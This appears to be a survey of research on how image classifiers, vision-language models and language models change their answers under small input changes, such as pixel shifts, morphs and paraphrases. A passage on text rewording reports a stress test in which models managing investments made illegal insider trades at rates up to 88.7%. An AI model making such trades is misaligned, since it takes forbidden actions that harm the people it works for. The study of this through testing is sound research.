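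For example, max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, with the number that drops off one end moving to the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The results add up to 2 and 4 without the blur, but to 3 in both cases with it.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 gave different labels to two random shifts of the same photograph 10.8% of the time without the blur and 8.7% with it. For AlexNet, the share fell from 21.8% to 17.5%. The blur also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards detail. In ImageNet-P's rotation and noise sequences, ResNet-50's label changed less often with the blur.

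Most of the flips remained. Azulay and Weiss explain why in a later version of their paper, using the same row of seven numbers. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then keeping every second number gives 0, 4, 4, 0 before the shift and 1, 6, 1, 0 after it. Both totals are 8, so the blur has worked. But if the next step sets every number below 5 to zero, the rows become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0, 0, and the totals differ again. Networks need nonlinear steps like this because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single one. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels.

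Zhang also let a network learn its own blur on CIFAR-10. The learned blur gave less consistent labels than the fixed one it started from. As with data augmentation, the training did not directly reward stability.

### Networks trained on billions of pictures

By 2024, researchers had two more ambitious remedies. One was to train on enormous collections of pictures in the hope that stability would follow. The other was to design networks whose output can't change under a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested both remedies with more realistic shifts, in which a new column of the scene enters the picture as an old one leaves.

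They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible. The table gives results for shifts of at most one pixel. "Worst shift" counts a photograph if any such shift changes the result, and "random shift" is the chance that a randomly chosen shift changes it. DINOv2 and open-CLIP are networks trained on very large datasets, and AFC is designed for cyclic shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Nearest picture changes, worst shift | Label flips, worst shift | Label flips, random shift |
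|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 34.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 43.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 37.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The third column concerns the network's internal representation of a picture, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that other programs can use. Shifman and Weiss used this list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. With DINOv2 and open-CLIP, the match changed for about 40% of photographs. They describe this as a significant change in the representation, but the test doesn't measure how far the representation moved. If two of the 1,300 pictures are almost equally similar to the photograph, a tiny movement can swap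 them. Label flips are much less common, but they matter more to someone who only needs a label.

Size and data helped keep labels stable, since DINOv2 changed its label about half as often as ResNet-50. But DINOv2 still has a form of downsampling, because it first cuts the picture into separate square patches, as a transformer, and a shift changes which pixels fall into which patch. In one example, its probability for "golf ball" rose and fell sharply as the crop moved sideways.

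The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's remedy, which needs no retraining. A program scores every crop of 140 by 140 pixels in a picture with a fixed formula and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. After a one-pixel shift, the picture still contains almost all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even random weights work as long as they are the same every time.

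Shifting a 224-by-224-pixel picture by up to one pixel gives 87 × 87 possible crops in total, and 83 × 83 of them appear in every shifted version. If the winning crop is equally likely to be any of these 87 × 87, there is a (83/87)², or 91%, chance that it appears in every version, which guarantees the same label. Otherwise the network may get a different crop, though it will often still give the same label. The 91% chance falls to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels, and the guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts. The method also lowers DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points because the network sees less of each picture.

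### Vision-language models

Vision-language models usually contain an image network that turns the picture into numbers for a language model, so they can inherit its sensitivity to shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five open models on NaturalBench, a collection of 7,600 questions about photographs, and two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on part of it. They moved each picture sideways by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, and pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. In other tests they added or removed a border of up to 16 pixels, shrank the picture by 10%, or rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction.

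Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, applied the same changes to newer open models, mainly using multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench. They calculated the probability of each option and took the highest, rather than having the models write their answers, so random word choice could not cause flips. The last three rows of the table come from their study and the others from Rosenfeld and colleagues. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

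| Model | Shifts: answers flipped | Shifts: images flipped at least once | Rotations: answers flipped | Rotations: images flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
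| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% | 22.9% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% | 35.5% | 25.9% | 34.1% |

The two collections contain different questions, so small differences between the upper and lower rows mean little. Adding or removing a border had about the same effect as a shift.

Some flips after a rotation may be correct. For example, the right answer to whether a squirrel is climbing up can depend on how the picture is turned. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated the questions that depend on orientation from the rest. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions flipped more often, but a considerable number of the other answers flipped too. Wani and colleagues also tested changes that can't move anything in the picture. On 100 images, a blur flipped 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, while changes in brightness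 or contrast flipped at most 1.8%.

The effect of shifts also depended on the type of question. At least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of the SEED-Bench images when it had to count objects, and for 14% when the question was about the scene as a whole.

#### Why the two shares differ

Each image is shifted in eight ways, and it counts as flipped if the classifier's answer changes for at least one of them. The share of images flipped is therefore two to three times the share of individual answers flipped. Shrinking the image by 10% produces only one altered version, so the two shares are equal.

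Qwen3-VL-2B's flips were concentrated in a minority of images. Shifts flipped 6.2% of its answers overall. If every image had the same independent 6.2% chance of a flipped answer at each of the eight shifts, about 40% of images would have at least one flip. Only 16.8% did, and those images averaged about three flips each.

The share of answers is the relevant figure for a user who sends one picture. The share of images measures how many pictures have an unstable answer, but it depends on how many shifts the tester tries, so two studies' figures are directly comparable only if both used the same number. Neither share gives the number of flips along the sequence, because both studies compared each version only with the original, not with its neighbours.

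#### Model size

Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't more stable, and their Gemma-3 results support this. On SEED-Bench, the 12-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model (53% against 47%), but its answers flipped about one and a half times as often. The difference was smaller on MMMU, a collection of questions from many academic subjects, where shifts flipped 8.8% of the larger model's answers and 7.9% of the smaller model's.

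In other results, larger models were more stable. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model flipped less often than the smaller one, especially after rotations. Among Shifman and Weiss's ordinary classifiers, the worst one-pixel shift flipped 10.2% of labels in a small ConvNeXt network and 5.7% in a large one. Size therefore has no consistent effect on stability. A model that relies more on the picture may become both more accurate and more sensitive to changes in it.

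#### Flips that correct an error

In one set of 27,944 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B changed from a right answer to a wrong one 694 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 618 times. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and comparing accuracy before and after the shift would miss most of them. For rotations, the counts were 390 and 262 out of 6,986, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

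Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right together occurred in 4.7% of the shifted images, while the overall flip rate for shifts was 6.2%. So roughly a quarter of the flips must have been from one wrong answer to another. The many corrections are also a sign of instability, since shifting a picture does not make it easier to classify.

### Near-ties and large jumps

A label can flip because the top two scores were almost tied or because the scores changed a lot. A user could avoid most near-tie flips by distrusting answers where the gap between the top two scores is small. Large changes are more troubling because the model may be confident both before and after the flip.

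Rosenfeld and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no, and the answer changed again at several other small shifts. The probability of "yes" changed by large amounts rather than staying near one half.

Jumps like this are less surprising given that a shift that looks small can change the pixel values a lot. A person hardly notices a one-pixel shift, but it can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge. By comparison, the attacks on ImageNet networks in the section on deliberate attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its full range.

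Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top label changed, partly to rule out near-ties as the only cause of the flips. For one version of ResNet-50, a one-pixel shift on a black background changed it by 9.3 percentage points on average. Near-ties alone would not produce so large a change, but we can't tell from an average how many of the flips were large jumps.

Near-ties probably still account for many flips. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, the model's confidence in an answer correlated at 0.76 with the answer's stability under changes to the picture, so less confident answers were usually less stable. Changes that flipped the answer also altered the model's internal activity more, on average, than changes that did not. Both results fit the flip inequality.

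A small change to an image can also alter the answer of a model that reasons in words first. Such a model chooses hundreds of tokens one after another, and a near-tie between candidates for any of them can change the rest of the text. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In one example, a slight change in exposure led Qwen3-VL-8B to write "another task" instead of "a new task", and it then predicted a different action by a robot.

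They compared what each model would write next for the original and the altered picture, given the same text so far. The probabilities of the top two tokens were less than 0.3 apart at 93.0% of the points where the choices differed, but at only 11.7% of the points where they agreed. Because the choices agreed far more often than they differed, about four in five of these close choices still came out the same. The model's margin on the original picture was also nearly useless for predicting whether an answer would flip. A near-tie much earlier in the text can thus change the final answer from one confident answer to another. This can't explain the butterfly example, because the model answered in one word.

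### Steering a model back to its original answer

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy that acts on these close choices while the model is writing. They call it flip-direction steering. It changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of pictures in which a slight change flips the model's answer.
2. Record the hidden state at the end of the question for both pictures in each pair, and subtract one from the other.
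3. Find the eight directions that best account for these differences. In one test, eight directions out of 4,096 accounted for about half of the total squared difference, compared with 5% for random numbers.
4. While the model answers a new question, watch the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. Start steering when it falls below 0.3 and stop when it rises above 0.7.
5. While steering, remove half or all of the hidden state's component along the eight directions, then choose the token again.

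Once the directions are known, the method doesn't need the original picture. Jung and colleagues tested it on two models with nine combinations of questions and picture changes. The changes included exposure, JPEG compression, a smudged lens, and rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees in medical images. At least one of these small rotations flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer for 57% of 192 medical images and Gemma-3-12B's answer for 63% of 200.

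Steering restored between 44% and 67% of the flipped answers, depending on the model and the change, but it also altered some stable answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B and JPEG compression, it restored 66.3% of the flipped answers and changed 12.9% of the stable ones. At these rates, if compression flips the answers for 100 out of 1,000 pictures, steering restores 66 answers and changes 116 others, so more answers differ from the original than without steering. Steering reduces the number of changed answers only if compression flips more than about 16% of them. For the same model and the medical rotations, the threshold is about 24%.

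Jung and colleagues score each method by combining three shares: the flipped answers it restores, the stable answers it keeps on altered pictures, and the answers it keeps on the original pictures. Their own method scored highest in all 18 tests, beating the strongest alternative by 2.8 points on average. They tuned it for each test but ran the alternatives with their recommended settings, which may explain part of this small lead. The method needs new directions for each model, type of question and type of change. It also needs access to the hidden states, which companies don't offer for their closed models. The researchers designed it to restore the original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

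### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in these tests are out of date, so their flip rates are a poor guide to what current models do. ResNet-50 dates from the previous decade, and the makers of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL have long since replaced them.

Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models released in 2026 that now have successors. The test used physics questions that need several steps of reasoning, and changed each picture's exposure instead of shifting the picture. Each picture came in 15 versions, brighter or darker by about half a stop, a difference that a viewer might notice side by side but that leaves the content intact. At least one version changed the answer for 9.6% of pictures with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B. Models that were more accurate on the original pictures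 changed their answers less often.

Each picture had 15 versions, so the share of individual answers that flipped could be much lower. For GPT-5.5 it could be anywhere from 0.6%, if each affected picture flipped once, to 9.6%, if each flipped every time. Some of these flips may also be random, since each picture had 15 chances to flip. But the two models tended to flip on the same pictures. Of the 41 pictures that flipped GPT-5.5's answer, 31 (76%) also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's, compared with 47.6% of all pictures. Some questions are evidently harder for both models to answer consistently.

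## Sequences that pass gradually from one category to another

A series that runs gradually from one category to another should contain a point where the classifier's label flips, unlike a series of shifted photographs. The position of the flip varies, as does how sharply the classifier's internal activity changes around it. Psychologists have studied people's responses to such series since the 1950s, and researchers later ran versions of their experiments on neural networks.

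### How people hear and see a gradual series

Liberman, Harris and colleagues (1957), in *The discrimination of speech sounds within and across phoneme boundaries*, asked whether listeners tell two sounds apart more easily when the sounds belong to different speech categories. They used artificial syllables that changed in even steps from /ba/ to /da/. Each step altered the start of the syllable's second formant, one of the bands of strong frequencies in a voice.

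The two main tasks in experiments of this kind are identification, in which people name each sound, and discrimination, in which they try to tell neighbouring sounds apart. The names change abruptly over a narrow part of the series, although the sounds change evenly. Discrimination is best in that part, so American listeners could tell a /ba/ from a /da/ more easily than they could tell apart two versions of /ba/ that differed by just as much. Psychologists call this combination categorical perception.

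Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, list studies that use gradual sequences outside speech, including musical intervals, colours from blue to green, and morphs between familiar faces, such as Kennedy's and Clinton's. Another study showed monkeys morphs from dogs to cats.

A discrimination peak can have a simple cause. In a common version of the task, called ABX, the listener hears sounds A and B and then X, which repeats one of them, and has to say which. Suppose a listener remembers only the name of each sound. If A and B got the same name, the listener has to guess. If they got different names, the listener picks the one whose name matches that of X. Let p be the chance of calling A "ba" and q the chance of calling B "ba". Averaged over both possibilities for X,

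chance of a correct answer = 1/2 + (p − q)²/2.

For two items within a category, p and q might be 0.95 and 0.90, which gives 50.1%, hardly better than guessing. For two items on opposite sides of the boundary, they might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 82%.

This listener might have heard every difference and forgotten it before X arrived, so the peak alone can't show that people hear only categories. *The myth of categorical perception* (McMurray, 2022) says that speech researchers widely regard the effect as an artifact of what the tasks demand. With neural networks, researchers can avoid this difficulty by measuring how far apart two inputs are inside the network, without relying on its answers.

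### Why learning stretches the space between categories

A network that learns to sort inputs gives more weight to the features that distinguish the categories and less to the rest. Suppose each input has ten features, two that always differ between the categories and eight that vary at random. Two inputs from the same category differ in four features on average, and two from different categories differ in six. If learning triples the weight of the useful features and halves the weight of the others, the average weighted difference becomes 2 within a category and 8 between categories.

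Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, trained small networks first to reproduce their inputs without any information about categories, and then to sort them with feedback. Learning to sort generally moved the categories apart in the network's inner layer and drew the members of each category together. The change was small when most features distinguished the categories, because the categories were already far apart. When very few did, the network discarded so much information that all distances shrank, and the categories separated less.

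This accounts for the greater distance between categories but not for a peak at the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's explanation starts from noise. Activity in a brain varies from moment to moment, and many artificial networks train with dropout, which switches off units at random. Far from a boundary, this noise does no harm, but close to one, it can push an input into the wrong category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that when a layer has many units, keeping as much information as possible about the category means minimising

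½ × the average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x).

F_cat(x) measures how quickly the category probabilities change around the input x. F_code(x) measures how sensitive the layer's activity is to small changes in x, given the layer's noise. If the probability p of one category follows the S-shaped curve used earlier to find the crossing point, with steepness k, then F_cat is k²p(1 − p), which is largest where p is one half. In the paper's simplest experiment, each input was a single number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5. F_cat was 4 at the boundary between the two categories and about 0.28 at x = 1, well inside one of them.

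Sensitivity should be concentrated near the boundary because this lowers half the average of F_cat divided by sensitivity. Suppose a layer has 10 units of sensitivity to divide between two equally common inputs, one near the boundary with an F_cat of 9 and another with an F_cat of 1. An even split gives ½ × the average of 9/5 and 1/5, or 0.5. Giving 7.5 units to the input near the boundary and 2.5 to the other gives 0.4. Greater sensitivity also makes neighbouring inputs easier to tell apart, which produces the discrimination peak.

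Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal then looked for the peak in trained networks. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activity produced by neighbouring images in a series. In a series that turned a handwritten 4 into a 9, the distances were fairly even before training, but after training they had a clear peak where the label changed. They also lined up many series between digits at the point where the label changed and averaged them. The peak appeared in all three hidden layers and was most pronounced in the deepest.

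A repeat of the test used a network that distinguished cats from dogs with about 95% accuracy. Each series of images went from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog, so parts of it stayed within one category. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images differed clearly only where the series crossed the cat–dog boundary. In the early layers, the distance between neighbouring images mostly followed changes in the pixels and was largest where a tongue appeared. A peak in distance can therefore come from uneven steps in the series. Comparing layers, or comparing the network with an untrained copy, helps to rule this out.

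The stretching also helps explain why classifiers can give confident labels to morphs that people hesitate over. If the activity changes quickly near the boundary, the scores usually do too, and only a few images in the series have nearly tied scores.

### The numbers 10 and 100 in language models

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a similar jump where numbers gain a digit. He tested six language models from five families, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences, recorded the models' hidden states and measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of numbers.

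He then compared these distances with two predictions. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so that 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The second added a fixed amount to that difference when the numbers were on opposite sides of 10. The second prediction had a higher rank correlation with the measured distances in every layer of the main analysis, for all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step elsewhere.

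The table shows how much the added amount improved the correlation in this test and in the others. A negative value means the plain prediction fitted better.

| Series | Boundary tested | Change in correlation, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 4 to 20 | 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Numbers 11 to 19 | 15 | Negative for all six |
| Numbers 70 to 130 | 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Numbers 130 to 170 | 150 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
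| Temperatures from −20 to 100 °C | About 22 °C, between cold and hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Invented words, no order given | Arbitrary | −0.023 to +0.004 |
| Invented words, order explained | Arbitrary | +0.004 to +0.017 |

The controls at 15 and 150 make it unlikely that a boundary at an arbitrary point would improve the fit as much. The larger gain at 100 is hard to compare with the gain at 10 because the numbers from 70 to 130 span a factor of less than two, while those from 4 to 20 span a factor of five. The same added amount therefore makes more difference in the higher range.

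Cacioli concludes that a change in the format of the input is enough to produce the jump, without any knowledge of the categories. Going from 9 to 10 is a small step in quantity but adds a character to the text. Most of the models also split 10 into more tokens than 9, but Llama 3 uses one token for each and still showed the jump, so token count can't be the whole explanation. The version of Llama without instruction training showed it too. The temperature result is weaker evidence because the line between cold and hot is vague and depends on context, and a model might still show a jump at a sharper boundary in meaning.

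The jump is a poor predictor of how the models classify numbers. When Cacioli asked them to sort the numbers by whether they had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen changed their answer near 10, and Qwen did so one or two numbers late. Llama favored the same answer throughout, and the answers from Mistral and Phi showed no usable boundary.

Cacioli couldn't test for a discrimination peak. Four models identified the larger of two numbers with at least 99.9% accuracy, too high for a peak to show, and the other two were at chance. The gap between the scores for the two answers was slightly larger when the numbers were on opposite sides of 10, for instance 8.39 against 7.77 for Llama. In Llama, he also pushed the hidden states along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. This changed the gap by 0.62 in an early layer but by only 0.02 in a middle layer, where the jump was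 clearer. A clear jump in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model's answers depend on it.

### Blending pixels and moving through latent space

The result of a morph test also depends on how the tester makes the intermediate images. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the two pictures, pixel by pixel. An image 30% of the way from a cat to a dog is then 70% cat and 30% dog at every pixel, and it looks like a double exposure of the two animals.

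Latent interpolation uses a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The tester finds a code for each of the two pictures, moves from one code to the other in equal steps, and generates an image at each step. Halfway between a 4 and a 9, this can produce a single digit whose top is partly closed. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose this method because blending pixels only superimposes the original pictures.

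Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared the two methods on handwritten digits. They left dropout on after training, so the network gave slightly different probabilities each time it ran on the same image. From these runs they calculated two measures of uncertainty:

- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average probabilities. It is zero if one label has all the probability and highest if all labels are equally likely.
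- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate runs. It is high when each run is confident but the runs favour different labels.

Suppose an image lies between a 1 and a 7. If every run gives each digit a probability of 50%, the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The runs all predict that the image could be either digit. If half the runs give 1 a probability of 100% and the other half give 7 a probability of 100%, the average is still 50% each and the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is also 1 bit. This disagreement between runs means that the training data haven't determined how the network should treat the image.

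Entropy rose along both kinds of path wherever the digit was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent path but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel path. The same difference appeared at the halfway points between 3,000 random pairs of digits. Both kinds of image were ambiguous, but only the pixel blends looked unlike the digits the network had seen. A tester who blends pixels and measures only entropy can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity and how much from unfamiliarity.

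The distinction between mutual information and entropy also matters for detecting attacks. Smith and Gal used each measure to separate attacked photographs of cats and dogs from ordinary and noisy ones. For one standard step-by-step attack, the AUROC was 0.73 for mutual information and 0.07 for entropy. The network gave its wrong labels for attacked photographs higher confidence than it usually gave its labels for ordinary ones, many of which it treated as ambiguous. A detector that looked for high entropy would therefore have flagged borderline photographs and missed the attacked ones.

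A path between latent codes can pass through regions that produce meaningless shapes, some of which the network classifies with high confidence. This happened with some codes far from those of the training images, including one whose shape the network labelled "2". Combining several networks trained from different starting values removed some of these overconfident regions. People still need to look at the images before treating them as steps between two categories.

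### Where people and models are unsure

People don't see a pixel blend in proportion to its ingredients. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, blended pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10 and told 81 people which two categories each blend contained. The participants estimated the proportions and rated their confidence. Their median estimates followed an S-shaped curve, much like the identification curves for speech. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest in the middle:

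| Share of the two photographs | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.79 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.63 |

These judgements matter for a training method called mixup, which blends photographs and their labels in the same proportions. A blend with 25% of a dog photograph gets a label that is 25% "dog". This pushes the network's output to change linearly with the proportions of the blend, whereas people's estimates follow a curve.

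The averages also hide large differences between images. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. In such blends, one photograph probably has stronger outlines that hide the other. In a separate task, 70 people chose the most evenly mixed image from a series of eleven. Their choices averaged close to the true midpoint, but for 101 of 249 pairs, at least one version of the task gave a midpoint that was off by 15 percentage points or more. The middle image of a series is therefore not always a borderline case, and a classifier that assigns it to one category with high confidence may agree with people.

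Collins and colleagues used blurry, low-resolution photographs, and telling people the two categories may have influenced what they saw. When eight people could assign probabilities to any category, they sometimes chose one that was in neither photograph.

A series of images can also become unclear without approaching another category. For *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) cropped or corrupted pictures of ten kinds of mammal at ten levels of severity. For each picture, 134 people either named a mammal or said they couldn't tell. The researchers then compared the spread of these answers with the probabilities from image classifiers that could also abstain.

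The researchers compared classifiers' answers with people's using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If half the people say "tiger" and half can't tell, while a classifier gives "tiger" a probability of 100%, the distance is about 0.54. The best of the 40 combinations of network and abstention method averaged about the same distance, 0.543, on the damaged pictures. With the simplest abstention method, the Swin Transformer network averaged 0.106 on clear pictures and 0.625 on damaged ones.

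The distance alone doesn't show whether a classifier was overconfident or underconfident. But the method with the largest distances on damaged pictures, up to 0.767, gave almost no probability to abstaining even on pictures that contained none of the ten mammals. This suggests that overconfidence was a large part of the problem. The networks had trained only on clear pictures, with at most 1,250 for each mammal, so larger models may do better. Singh and Pakrashi's results for faces showed that a mismatch can also occur on undamaged pictures.

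### Grading how unfamiliar an image is

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising images that belong to none of a system's training categories. The usual test mixes images from the training categories with images from other categories and checks whether the detector separates them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the labels can make this division arbitrary. A test might count "African elephant" as familiar and "African bush elephant" as new. It might also count a picture of an athlete as new even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is a training category.

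Long and colleagues compare this to the sorites paradox, since no exact amount of difference makes an image unfamiliar. They therefore measure the degree of difference instead of ruling on each image:

1. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A mathematical transformation divides the list into one half for content, such as the kind of animal, and another for style, such as photograph or drawing. Long and colleagues found this transformation using pairs of phrases that differed only in content or only in style.
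3. For each half, the program measures the distance from the image to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training collection, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories.
4. The researchers divide each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 groups. They sorted 11.6 million images from a larger version of ImageNet in this way.

The eight detection methods tested were all built on ResNet-50. For most of them, the AUROC was nearly 40 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) at the largest difference in content than at the smallest. The simplest method, which treats an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's top probability is low, gained about 5.6 points for each extra level of difference in content and lost about 2 for each extra level of difference in style. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about 1 point per level of content, so they seem to rely on something other than content. A detector's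 overall score on an ordinary test therefore depends heavily on how many of the new images resemble the training data.

Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, and several methods flagged the images as unfamiliar more reliably the further the style was from ordinary photographs. A detector could therefore flag a picture of a familiar object because the object is made of cut paper. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the detector is for.

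The grading relies on CLIP instead of people, so it is only as good as CLIP. The division into content and style is also imperfect. Using only the style half, CLIP still classified 7.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. In real collections, images that differ more in content also tend to differ more in style. Only 898 of the 11.6 million images combined the largest difference in content with the smallest in style, and none combined the reverse.

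A detector in use still needs a cut-off, but Long and colleagues' groups can't show where its output changes, because each level contains different photographs rather than successive versions of the same one.

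## Language models judging graded cases

Differences between texts are harder to measure than differences between pixels, so anyone testing a language model's verdicts must first decide which inputs count as nearly identical.

### What counts as a small change in text

Counting changed letters or words is a poor measure. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses pairs of questions that differ only in one verb, such as "approve" and "oppose". The change is tiny, but a consistent model should reverse its answer. A paraphrase, on the other hand, can replace almost every word without affecting the correct answer. Testers therefore choose changes by what they do to the meaning. They mostly use three kinds:

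- A step along a scale raises one quantity, such as a price, and leaves everything else alone.
- A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning.
- A reordering moves parts of a text around, for example by putting a rule's exceptions first.

The steps in a graded series are ordered, so a tester can count how often the verdict flips from one step to the next. The steps can still be uneven. Going from 9 to 10 adds a digit, and Cacioli found an unusually large change in models' hidden states at that point. Paraphrases have no natural order, so the tester compares the verdicts they produce instead of counting flips.

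Someone also has to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked three annotators to compare each rewritten safety policy with the original on six points, including how strongly it forbids something, which exceptions it allows and who has to justify an action. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged.

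One of their examples shows how hard this is. The original rule is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The version with synonyms is "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." Most readers would treat these as the same rule, but a lawyer might not, because a manager can authorize the release of a customer's data, while consent would normally have to come from the customer. Different verdicts from a model under the two rules may therefore occasionally be justified.

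The amount of rewording matters too. In a side experiment, Libert and colleagues used an existing test in which a model manages investments and can trade illegally on inside information. Changing the name of the stock, the manager or the model's tools had fairly weak effects on how often models made the illegal trade. Changing the company's name or the formatting had moderate effects, and rewriting the sentences had strong ones. Across all variants, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% to 88.7%.

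### Boundaries drawn from examples in a prompt

The distance between two texts is easy to define if they consist of numbers. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) used this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* to map where language models change their labels. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. In this study, each example was a pair of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar", and the model had to label a new pair.

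The researchers generated the examples from tasks with a known boundary, such as a straight line or a circle. To make each map, they then queried the model separately about each of the 2,500 points on a 50-by-50 grid. They used the label with the higher score for open models and the label the model wrote for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Each row of the grid is an ordered sequence of 50 inputs. If a straight line separates the two labels, a perfect classifier changes its label at most once per row. But on one such task, with 128 examples each, all six language models produced fragmented maps, with patches of one label inside the region of the other. Standard classifiers such as support vector machines produced much smoother boundaries.

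Accuracy can be high even when rows contain unnecessary flips. Suppose 50 isolated points in the interior of the grid have the wrong label and the other 2,450 are correct. Accuracy is 98%, but each isolated point adds two flips to its row, so the average row has two unnecessary flips. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on points drawn from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covers the gaps between clusters.

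Shuffling the same 32 examples changed the map of the model's decision boundary, and so did swapping the label names. Storing the model's weights at lower precision flipped predictions mainly where the two labels had almost equal probabilities, as expected.

Several obvious remedies failed. Going from 8 examples to 256 made the models more accurate but left the regions fragmented. Larger models didn't have consistently smoother boundaries, and fine-tuning a model (training it further) on the examples in the prompt didn't help either. Four other approaches worked better:

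- Fine-tuning on 1,000 artificial tasks of the same kind made the boundaries smoother. Training only on straight-line tasks also helped with curved boundaries and with three or four labels.
- Fine-tuning the layers that read and combine the input worked better than fine-tuning only the last layer, which produces the scores.
- Adding examples at the points where the model was least certain gave smoother maps and higher accuracy than adding random ones. This requires correct labels for those points, which the researchers took from a separate, accurate classifier.
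- Small networks trained from scratch for such tasks learned smooth boundaries. The smaller ones generalized better than the larger ones.

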